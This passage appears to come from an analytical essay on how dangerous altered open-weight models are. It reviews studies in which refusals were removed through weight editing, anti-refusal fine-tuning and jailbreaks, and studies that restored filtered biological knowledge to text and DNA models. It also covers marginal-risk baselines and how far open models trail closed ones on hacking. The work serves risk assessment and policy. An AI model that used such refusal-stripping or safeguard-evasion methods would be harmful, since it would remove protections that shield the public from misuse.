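The edited models scored close to the originals on general tests. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on grade-school mathematics. But the edit did not always remove refusals. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 63 percent when it had no other instructions, but to 4 percent when the prompt included Meta's standard safety instructions. The edited Qwen 72B gave harmful answers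 to nearly 80 percent in both cases.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), examined 11 sets of prompts that models should or do decline, including harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. It found a different refusal direction for each set. Adding any of these directions increased refusals in much the same way, but the wording of the refusals differed. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete or impossible requests. So a model without safety refusals may still point out that a question can't be answered as asked, which helps any user, including one with bad intentions.

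A model's ability to recognise harm may also survive the removal of refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises earlier experiments in which models still represented a request internally as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. If the same is true of stripped variants, they can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuse the harmful ones.

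### GLM-5.3 before and after

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for larger or more advanced models. Two years later, Anthropic tested it on GLM-5.3, which is so large that it needs data-centre hardware. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The 100 percent figure is for a copy whose weights Anthropic had edited to remove refusals, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), an article on the findings.

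The original GLM-5.3 refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. After the edit, which cost a few thousand dollars in computing, it refused 2 to 12 percent. Anthropic found no drop in its performance on science questions. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are risky. But the result closely matches what FAR.AI and Arditi et al. found in other models.

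If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, the compliance rate rose from under 10 percent to between 88 and 98 percent. With accuracy unchanged, effective dangerous capability would then have risen by a factor of at least 8.8. The true increase may be smaller, because a model can give a vague or incomplete answer without refusing.

The science result also doesn't show whether the edited model is as good at hacking as the original. Science questions test knowledge that matters for chemical and biological weapons, but an attack on a computer system takes a long series of actions. A model could answer every science question as well as before and still be slightly worse at carrying out a plan.

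Removing refusals also can't take a model past the limit of its ability. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 percent. A copy that never refused but was otherwise identical would still fail most attempts.

### Does removal damage the model?

Changing a model's weights can make the model less capable. If removing refusals reduces its ability enough, the variant could be less dangerous than the original, and some of the evidence suggests this.

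Dombrowski and colleagues tested models on 100 harmless trivia questions and had an AI model grade the answers. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the score of the smallest Llama from 80 to 58 percent and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 93 to 70 percent. The 405-billion-parameter model lost five points. Refusal ablation lowered scores much less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost one point, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen lost five and the largest Qwen lost none.

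The fine-tuned models may not have forgotten anything, since their multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. In the sample training answers the researchers published, the assistant tends to agree to help and then ask the user for more details. Models trained on such answers may have learned a less informative style, much as weak demonstrations held back the password-locked models. Someone with better training examples might avoid most of the loss.

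Arditi and colleagues found that edited models did consistently worse on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest model in each of the five families they studied lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which models often refuse to answer, so the edited models' greater willingness to answer might explain the drop. Two of the 13 models, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, also had changes on some tests that were too large for chance to explain.

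The formula gives a way to work out how much damage would be enough. The variant has a lower effective dangerous capability than the original only if:

variant's accuracy < original's accuracy × (original's compliance ÷ variant's compliance)

For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the threshold on the right-hand side is 85 × (3 ÷ 80), or about 3 percent. Random guessing would get 25 percent, so no realistic amount of damage could make this variant less dangerous than the original on this measure. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which already complied with 75 percent of requests, the threshold is about 64 percent. Its accuracy after fine-tuning was 67 percent, so losing a few more points would have made it less dangerous than the original. The smallest Qwen did fall below its threshold. It already refused little, and fine-tuning made it less accurate and less compliant.

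The objection is therefore right about weak models that seldom refuse, especially after crude fine-tuning. But for a capable model that refuses most harmful requests, removing refusals increases compliance far more than it reduces any ability these studies measured.

Long tasks are harder to judge because small losses add up. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. At 98 percent reliability per step, it succeeds about 67 percent of the time, and at 95 percent only about 36 percent. (These figures are also illustrative, and assume that errors at different steps are independent.) A three-point loss would barely show up on trivia and multiple-choice questions, so they can't rule out a serious loss of performance on long tasks such as a prolonged cyberattack. But the original model also fails to finish if it refuses any of the 20 steps. And someone who strips an open-weight model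 still has the original, and can use it for every step it doesn't refuse.

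## What further training on dangerous tasks adds

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it on dangerous tasks, so that it becomes more capable as well as more willing. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025, and published a detailed account of the results.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the procedure malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know the most harm anyone could do with the model once its weights were public. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra post-training.

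The researchers made one version that differed from the original only in its refusals. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained two more variants to be more capable, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers combined the anti-refusal training with practice in searching the web while reasoning and with questions from published and in-house biology datasets. Early runs showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

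They compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They gave these three no extra training and used jailbreaks to get past their refusals.

On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the variant exceeded the experts' score of about 20 percent. The variant did much worse at practical troubleshooting. OpenAI reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent on a test of repairing published laboratory protocols. The variant scored one point higher than o3 on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, but lower than o3 on the other in-house biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit,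 it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

The researchers trained the cybersecurity variant on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems and solving related puzzles. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the score on these by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every model failed every attempt on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

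Wallace and colleagues conclude that the variants remained below o3 overall. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the variants did not reach High in either field.

### Refusals, tools and training

The biology variant differs from the original in several ways at once, so its higher scores could have more than one cause. It is tempting to write the gain as a sum:

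variant's score − original's score = gain from removing refusals + gain from browsing + gain from training

The size of each term depends on the order in which the changes are made. In an invented example, a model that refuses scores 0 with or without a web browser, and a model that complies scores 30 without one and 40 with one. If the browser comes first, it adds nothing and removing refusals adds 40. If removing refusals comes first, it adds 30 and the browser adds 10. The total is 40 either way, but the browser's share is zero in the first case and a quarter in the second.

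The original model refused the written questions, so a large part of the rise from zero may be ability it already had. A better measure of what the training added is the difference between the capability-trained variant and the version with only its refusals removed, with both given the same tools.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology variant's improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. That leaves a smaller part for the biology training, though they don't say how much. Some of the gain from browsing was available without altering the weights, because OpenAI had already trained the released gpt-oss to use a browser and anyone who runs the model can connect one. The rest came from practice that made the model better at searching. In both cases, the facts the model found came from the web rather than its weights.

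The cybersecurity results show the effect of the training alone more clearly, because the original gpt-oss never refused those tests and browsing rarely helped. The trained variant didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. The effect of practice on hacking challenges was too small to distinguish from chance.

Training could still make a model much better at hacking. The variant usually failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on these general skills, so a few hundred more exercises could improve them only a little. Z.ai's much longer post-training of GLM-5.3 improved both its general programming and its ability to exploit vulnerabilities. The two results are compatible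 if hacking depends heavily on the ability to carry out long tasks, and that ability takes a lot of training to improve.

Repeated attempts are another way to raise a score without training. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75 percent of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker using a private machine to search public code for vulnerabilities might be able to make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

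### How far the result bounds what others could do

OpenAI made these variants with the same reinforcement learning methods that it uses for its reasoning models. Very few people outside the leading laboratories could have done this in 2025, and most of those who post altered models online only remove refusals. The biology variant is therefore better evidence of how dangerous an altered copy of gpt-oss can be than of how dangerous a typical one is. If a leading laboratory tries hard to make a model dangerous and gets a modest result, a less skilled group will probably do no better.

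This conclusion is only probable because the experiment did not test every way of making the model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and had gaps, such as having no examples of real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They gave the model fairly basic tools and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining text. OpenAI did ask the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticize the method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, which led it to add training data on protocol errors and try stronger tools. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed rigorous estimates of worst-case behavior under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

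The bound also becomes less reliable over time. OpenAI cannot recall the gpt-oss weights, so anyone can train them further with newer methods, which could achieve more than the best methods of August 2025 used in the test.

OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half in the pretraining text for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that the cut had little effect, and that an attacker might gain little from quickly training gpt-oss on more biology text. However, a model that has seen half of the material on a subject may have learned most of what the whole contains, so a model that has seen almost none of it would be a harder test of their inference.

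### Models that never learned the material

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second AI system to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

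The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that FAR.AI also used. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

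The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on up to 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which a few hundred steps can usually undo. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

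This supports a distinction between suppressing a model's knowledge after training and never teaching it. A model with suppressed knowledge often still has much of it in its weights, so a little training brings it back. Later experiments also support the distinction. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withheld medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method blanked out individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents. Restoring the largest model's performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens as restoring a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which also used harmless substitutes, reports experiments with several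 methods of removing an ability from a finished model, none of which both resisted further tampering and left neighbouring skills intact.

A model can still learn what was filtered out of its training data, and 10,000 steps is a small obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. The 305 million tokens amount to about one for every 1,800 in the model's original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing.

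That price excludes the training text, which may cost far more. The researchers used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents. Its creators reported spending over $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and tests, even though the material is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. However, nobody has measured how much the quality of the data matters.

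An attacker may not need to train the model. The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still read about them, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a paper's abstract along with a question about it. A model with web access could therefore look up some of the missing facts, as the gpt-oss variant presumably did when it browsed. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that the person could use the same search tool directly, so the model's help may be limited in such cases.

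Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. It may also work poorly for hacking, since much of the skill is ordinary programming.

### Restoring viruses to biological models

Some AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, which makes dangerous training data easier to identify. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, out of its training data so that the model would not help people design such viruses. Two teams tried to undo this exclusion in 2025.

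Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses. They measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next letter of DNA. Random guessing among the four letters gives a perplexity of 4.

| Median perplexity of Evo 2 | On the 110 training genomes | On 12 unseen genomes |
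|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| After fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| After fine-tuning on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model did barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped a lot on genomes the model had trained on, but only a little on unseen ones. On the unseen genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement may therefore come from memorizing particular genomes rather than from understanding viruses in general.

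The researchers also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system, although none of its training had included that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination, the original did no better than chance, the variant scored 0.59, and EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that a later attempt to repeat the fine-tuning with the help of an AI coding agent had a similar result, with a clear improvement on the training genomes and a smaller, statistically uncertain one on unseen genomes. They consider the actual risk from the altered Evo 2 low because other public models already outperform it.

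In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the training viruses had to be related to the viruses of interest. When they trained Evo 2 on a group of related viruses but left out one species, the model became as good at predicting that species as it was at predicting harmless DNA. This took 50 training steps, or less than an hour on one specialised chip. When they left out a whole genus, a broader grouping, one experiment showed partial improvement after 1,000 steps and another showed no significant improvement after 2,000. An attacker would therefore need data on close relatives of a virus, but not necessarily on the virus itself.

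Wei and colleagues also found signs that the original Evo 2 had some of the withheld ability. The task was to rank mutations in human viruses by their effects, with a score of 0 for no agreement with laboratory results and 1 for perfect agreement. The original model scored 0.034 using its ordinary output, and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning raised the score to 0.164. But they got 0.159 without changing the weights, by fitting a simple formula to the original model's internal activations. The excluded viruses evidently have enough in common with other organisms for a model to learn something about them indirectly.

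Part of that 0.159 came from laboratory measurements of 5,600 viral mutations, which the researchers needed to fit the formula. Evo 2 scored only about 53 percent higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained on ordinary language, when they used the same method on both. That puts Llama's score at around 0.10, so the measurements were useful even with a model that had no special training in genetics. All these scores are low, and Wei and colleagues don't consider the altered Evo 2 a real-world threat.

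Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't say how much of the lost ability they had restored. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, supplied such a comparison for protein models. They trained matching pairs of models, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and had almost no effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then almost entirely closed the gap. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost $47 to $79.

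They also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. In predicting the effects of viral mutations, this closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before any such training. Some of what filtering seemed to have taken away was therefore available without any of the withheld data. (The unfiltered model also improved when it got the same extra training, so it stayed well ahead.)

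It is unclear how this would turn out for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models took more computing to restore, even as a share of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less. If the first pattern continued, filtering could become a serious obstacle at the largest scales, but it has been observed only over a few-hundred-fold range of model sizes, which is not much to extrapolate from. Another limitation is that these experiments measure how well a model predicts sequences, and no established method converts that into the risk of someone making a dangerous virus.

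### How much comes from the original

The first premise of the latency argument is that a variant's dangerous ability comes from the original's weights. This is mostly right for the gpt-oss biology variant, apart from what the model found on the web. It is wrong, or at least incomplete, for a filtered model that has learned the missing material, because the original's weights supply the ability to read scientific text or recognise patterns in DNA, but the new data supplies the facts. The contributions of the weights and the data are hard to separate, as are those of a browser and the removal of refusals, because each may achieve little without the other.

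A defender of the argument could adopt a weaker premise, that the variant's ability comes from the original plus things an attacker could easily get anyway. This is plausible for Evo 2, because the coding agent in the experiment that Righetti and colleagues describe downloaded the viral genomes from a public database. Leaving those genomes out of the original's training data had therefore removed rather little of the danger posed by someone able to do the fine-tuning.

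The weaker premise fails when the data is scarce, for example when only one laboratory holds unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus. If someone with access trained a public model on those measurements and released the variant, its users would get much of the benefit of the data without seeing it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous biological data as well as the models. Their results give some reason to think this could work, because the protein models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families.

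## More dangerous compared with what

How much danger a variant adds depends on where its abilities come from, who might misuse it, and what those people could have done without it.

### Added hazard

*Added hazard* is the expected harm if the variant exists, minus the expected harm if only the original and the other alternatives do. Take one dangerous ability, such as writing software that exploits a browser flaw, and divide the people who might misuse it into groups. Then:

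added hazard = Σ N × H × (P with the variant − P without the variant)

For each group, N is the number of people or organisations in it, H is the harm each would do with the ability, and P is the chance that each has it. The sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose someone posts a refusal-stripped copy of an open-weight model. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Group | Number | Harm each would do | Chance without the variant | Chance with it | Added hazard |
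|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | 50 | 100 | 95% | 96% | 50 |
| Competent amateurs | 2,000 | 5 | 40% | 60% | 2,000 |
| Novices | 100,000 | 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 300 |

The added hazard totals 2,350 units of harm, on top of the 8,950 expected from these groups anyway. An expert team would do 20 times as much harm as an amateur, but expert teams account for only about 2 percent of the added hazard because nearly all of them would have had the ability regardless.

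The third premise of the latency argument therefore holds only in special cases, such as when everyone who might misuse the variant could just as easily get the same help elsewhere. The two values of P would then be equal in every group.

The formula is a simplification, because an expert team that already had the ability might use the variant to attack more often or more cheaply, which would raise H as well as P. H can also be negative for groups that would use the ability to prevent harm. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. They used the original model, however, so this result is an argument for a stripped copy only if the original refuses a lot of legitimate security work.

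Nobody has good figures for N or H. Model tests can at best inform P, and even then someone has to guess how a score translates into a person's chance of success. The formula is still useful for comparing two variants that the same people would misuse in the same way, because N and H are then the same for both.

### What people could do without the variant

Without the variant, a person has at least four ways to get the ability. They could alter the original themselves, trick the original into helping, use a different model, or rely on textbooks, ordinary software and their own skill. P without the variant is the chance that at least one of these works. The same people tend to be good at several of them, so it would be a mistake to treat the chances as independent. But the combined chance can't be lower than that of the best single route:

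P without the variant ≥ the largest of P(alter the original), P(trick the original), P(use another model), P(use no model)

Leaving a route out of an estimate can therefore make a variant look more dangerous than it is, but never less.

The chance of altering the original depends on what the conversion costs and whether the person can get the weights. The chance of tricking the original depends heavily on the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly available jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step with no malicious purpose stated.

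Someone who wants a browser exploit would therefore find a refusal-stripped GLM-5.2 hardly more willing to help than the original, because they can give the original the technical task without stating the reason. A stripped copy might add more danger for sensitive biology questions, because the original answered fewer of these than other Chinese models did, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The same variant can thus add almost no danger for one ability and substantial danger for another.

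### What a claim of added risk has to show

Researchers usually call this comparison *marginal risk*. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search.

Their framework has six parts. Anyone who claims that open models add risk should name the threat, meaning who would misuse a model and how. They should describe how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences already exist against it. They should then give evidence that open models increase the risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

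Most of the evidence on variants covers only part of this. FAR.AI compared models before and after it removed their refusals, which shows how they differ from the original but not from a search engine or a rival model. OpenAI came closer when it compared its gpt-oss variants with other open-weight models. Neither comparison covers how defenders would respond. A transcript of a stripped model explaining how to make a poison is even weaker evidence unless someone has checked whether the same explanation is already available elsewhere, such as in a library book.

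Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons, scams and disinformation, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They think this explains much of the disagreement about open models, because studies examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. A lack of evidence for marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is low, and they asked for more empirical work.

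Some of their judgments are now out of date. In February 2024 they cited automated vulnerability detection as a case of low marginal risk, partly because of experience with earlier technology. They expected the risk to change as models and defences did, and an open-weight model can now write complete exploits on its own.

### Before AI or after it

The "without" case can also leave AI out altogether. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a *pre-AI baseline* with a *post-AI baseline*. The first is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. The second includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

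The choice of baseline can change the answer a lot. The table above uses a post-AI baseline, since the amateurs' 40 percent chance includes help from other models. If their chance without any modern AI were 10 percent, the same variant would add 5,000 units for that group when measured from there, instead of 2,000. But most of those 5,000 units would come from models other people had already released, so it would be odd to attribute them all to this variant.

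A post-AI baseline has the opposite fault, because it rises with each release and lets small increases compound. Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it raises expected harm by no more than 5 percent over the current level, and each model uses the whole allowance. Starting from 100, expected harm is 105 after one release, 208 after 15 and 432 after 30, even though every developer has followed the rule. The ninth release would have broken a rule that capped the total rise at 50 percent above the pre-AI level.

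The problem can arise with only two releases. Suppose two companies each hold the variant from the table, and each will publish it whatever the other does. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference because the other copy will be online anyway, yet together the two releases add 2,350 units of harm.

Some developers' safety policies allow for such reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, examined the safety frameworks that 13 AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six of the developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

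Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and that it would then press for US regulation. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. The policy also said OpenAI would announce the change and keep stronger protections than the other developer. Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, neither company's copy in the example above would count as critical, because the threat could still occur with the other copy.

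Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably establish what these provisions require. It would have to know how capable a competitor's model is, although developers struggle to judge their own, and how good the competitor's protections are, although some may be secret. A mistake could lead the company to lower its safeguards in response to a danger that didn't exist.

Even a correct comparison with one competitor can miss increases in total risk. Some harms, such as bad effects on users' mental health, grow as more people use poorly protected models. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues add that it's hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find similar reasoning in research on dangerous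 viruses, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may add little risk, but that research is strictly regulated.

### What a decision changes

A good reply in defense of the post-AI baseline is that a measure meant to guide a decision should track what the decision changes. If a stripped model is already on a public website, a company that withholds an equivalent one prevents none of the harm and may deprive legitimate users of something useful. Williams and colleagues themselves call the general practice of assessing marginal risk "a sensible approach".

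The reply is right about a single decision, but people often apply it too narrowly, because a release can also change what other companies do. Williams and colleagues warn that one company's lax release could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at about the same time. If those reactions are predictable, they belong in the P that follows from the decision, and a company that counts only its own users underestimates its added hazard even by the post-AI standard.

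The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. A single company chooses whether to add one model to those that already exist. A government setting a rule for all companies chooses whether to allow a whole set of releases, so its decision changes the accumulated total. The two companies with identical variants can each correctly put their own added hazard at zero, while a regulator who could stop both can correctly put the hazard added by the two releases together at 2,350.

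*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting risk against both baselines would show when a series of small increases had added up to a large one. However, aggregate risk is harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so a comparison between two models can be meaningful even when nobody can estimate the probability that either would cause one.

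### As open models catch up

The alternatives also improve with time. Suppose a refusal-stripped copy of a leading closed model leaks, and at first nothing else available to the public is as capable. Several months later, someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability and easily bypassed refusals. From then on, P is about as high without the leaked copy as with it, so the leak's added hazard is close to zero.

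The leaked copy's added hazard falls because attackers have gained an alternative. The copy itself is as useful to them as ever, and the total hazard may be rising even as this added hazard declines.

How long this takes depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for a technically minded novice to problems for a security expert with over ten years' experience. Of the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

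The gap was wider on long attacks. AISI had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer such simulations and partly because a model may get stuck because it lacks persistence and planning, not hacking skill. Overall, it estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

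These figures may slightly overstate the lag, because the testers did not try to get the best performance out of the open models. An outsider who trained one further on hacking might narrow the gap. The open models are also cheaper to run. A full-length run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though extra runs would not help with a step that the model can never complete.

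The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of hacking ability in October 2026 and found that it matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Some of the variation comes from differences in method, and some from the uneven pace of the closed models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A jump like that can leave open models suddenly further behind, and AISI cautioned that its July figures did not predict how soon open models would match such a jump.

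### How close GLM-5.3 came

In the Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 built 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, Mythos Preview built 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Spanish-language blog of the company Donweb. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were about 12 and 14 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and, as Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. By this measure, the public got a model nearly equivalent to Mythos Preview four to five months after Anthropic announced it.

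CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3, in September, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that this was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The finding doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 came to closed models. The two assessments also used different kinds of measurement, which can disagree even about the same model.

Anthropic's count gives no partial credit. CAISI's usual overall rating, described in its report on GLM-5.2, combines results from several tests and accounts for how hard each task is. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has a 20 percent chance of solving it, the stronger one has about a 71 percent chance. The rating covers a range of hacking skills, so a model could rank high overall and still be poor at finishing exploits.

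One of the tests in the rating, ExploitBench, also gives partial credit. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and checks for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. A model's score is the share of these signs it produces across all the vulnerabilities, so a model that gets partway with every vulnerability can earn a respectable score without completing an attack.

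This happened with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. That was ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent but some way behind the leading models. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control with any of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the most capable models did so with 20 on average.

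Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and CAISI measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The scores look close, as Anthropic's counts do, but Z.ai and CAISI used different set-ups. In July, CAISI itself scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 in one assessment and 24 in another, so a three-point difference between testers means little.

The table shows how the apparent lag depends on the task.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
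|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, overall cyber rating | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | the best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic, full exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |

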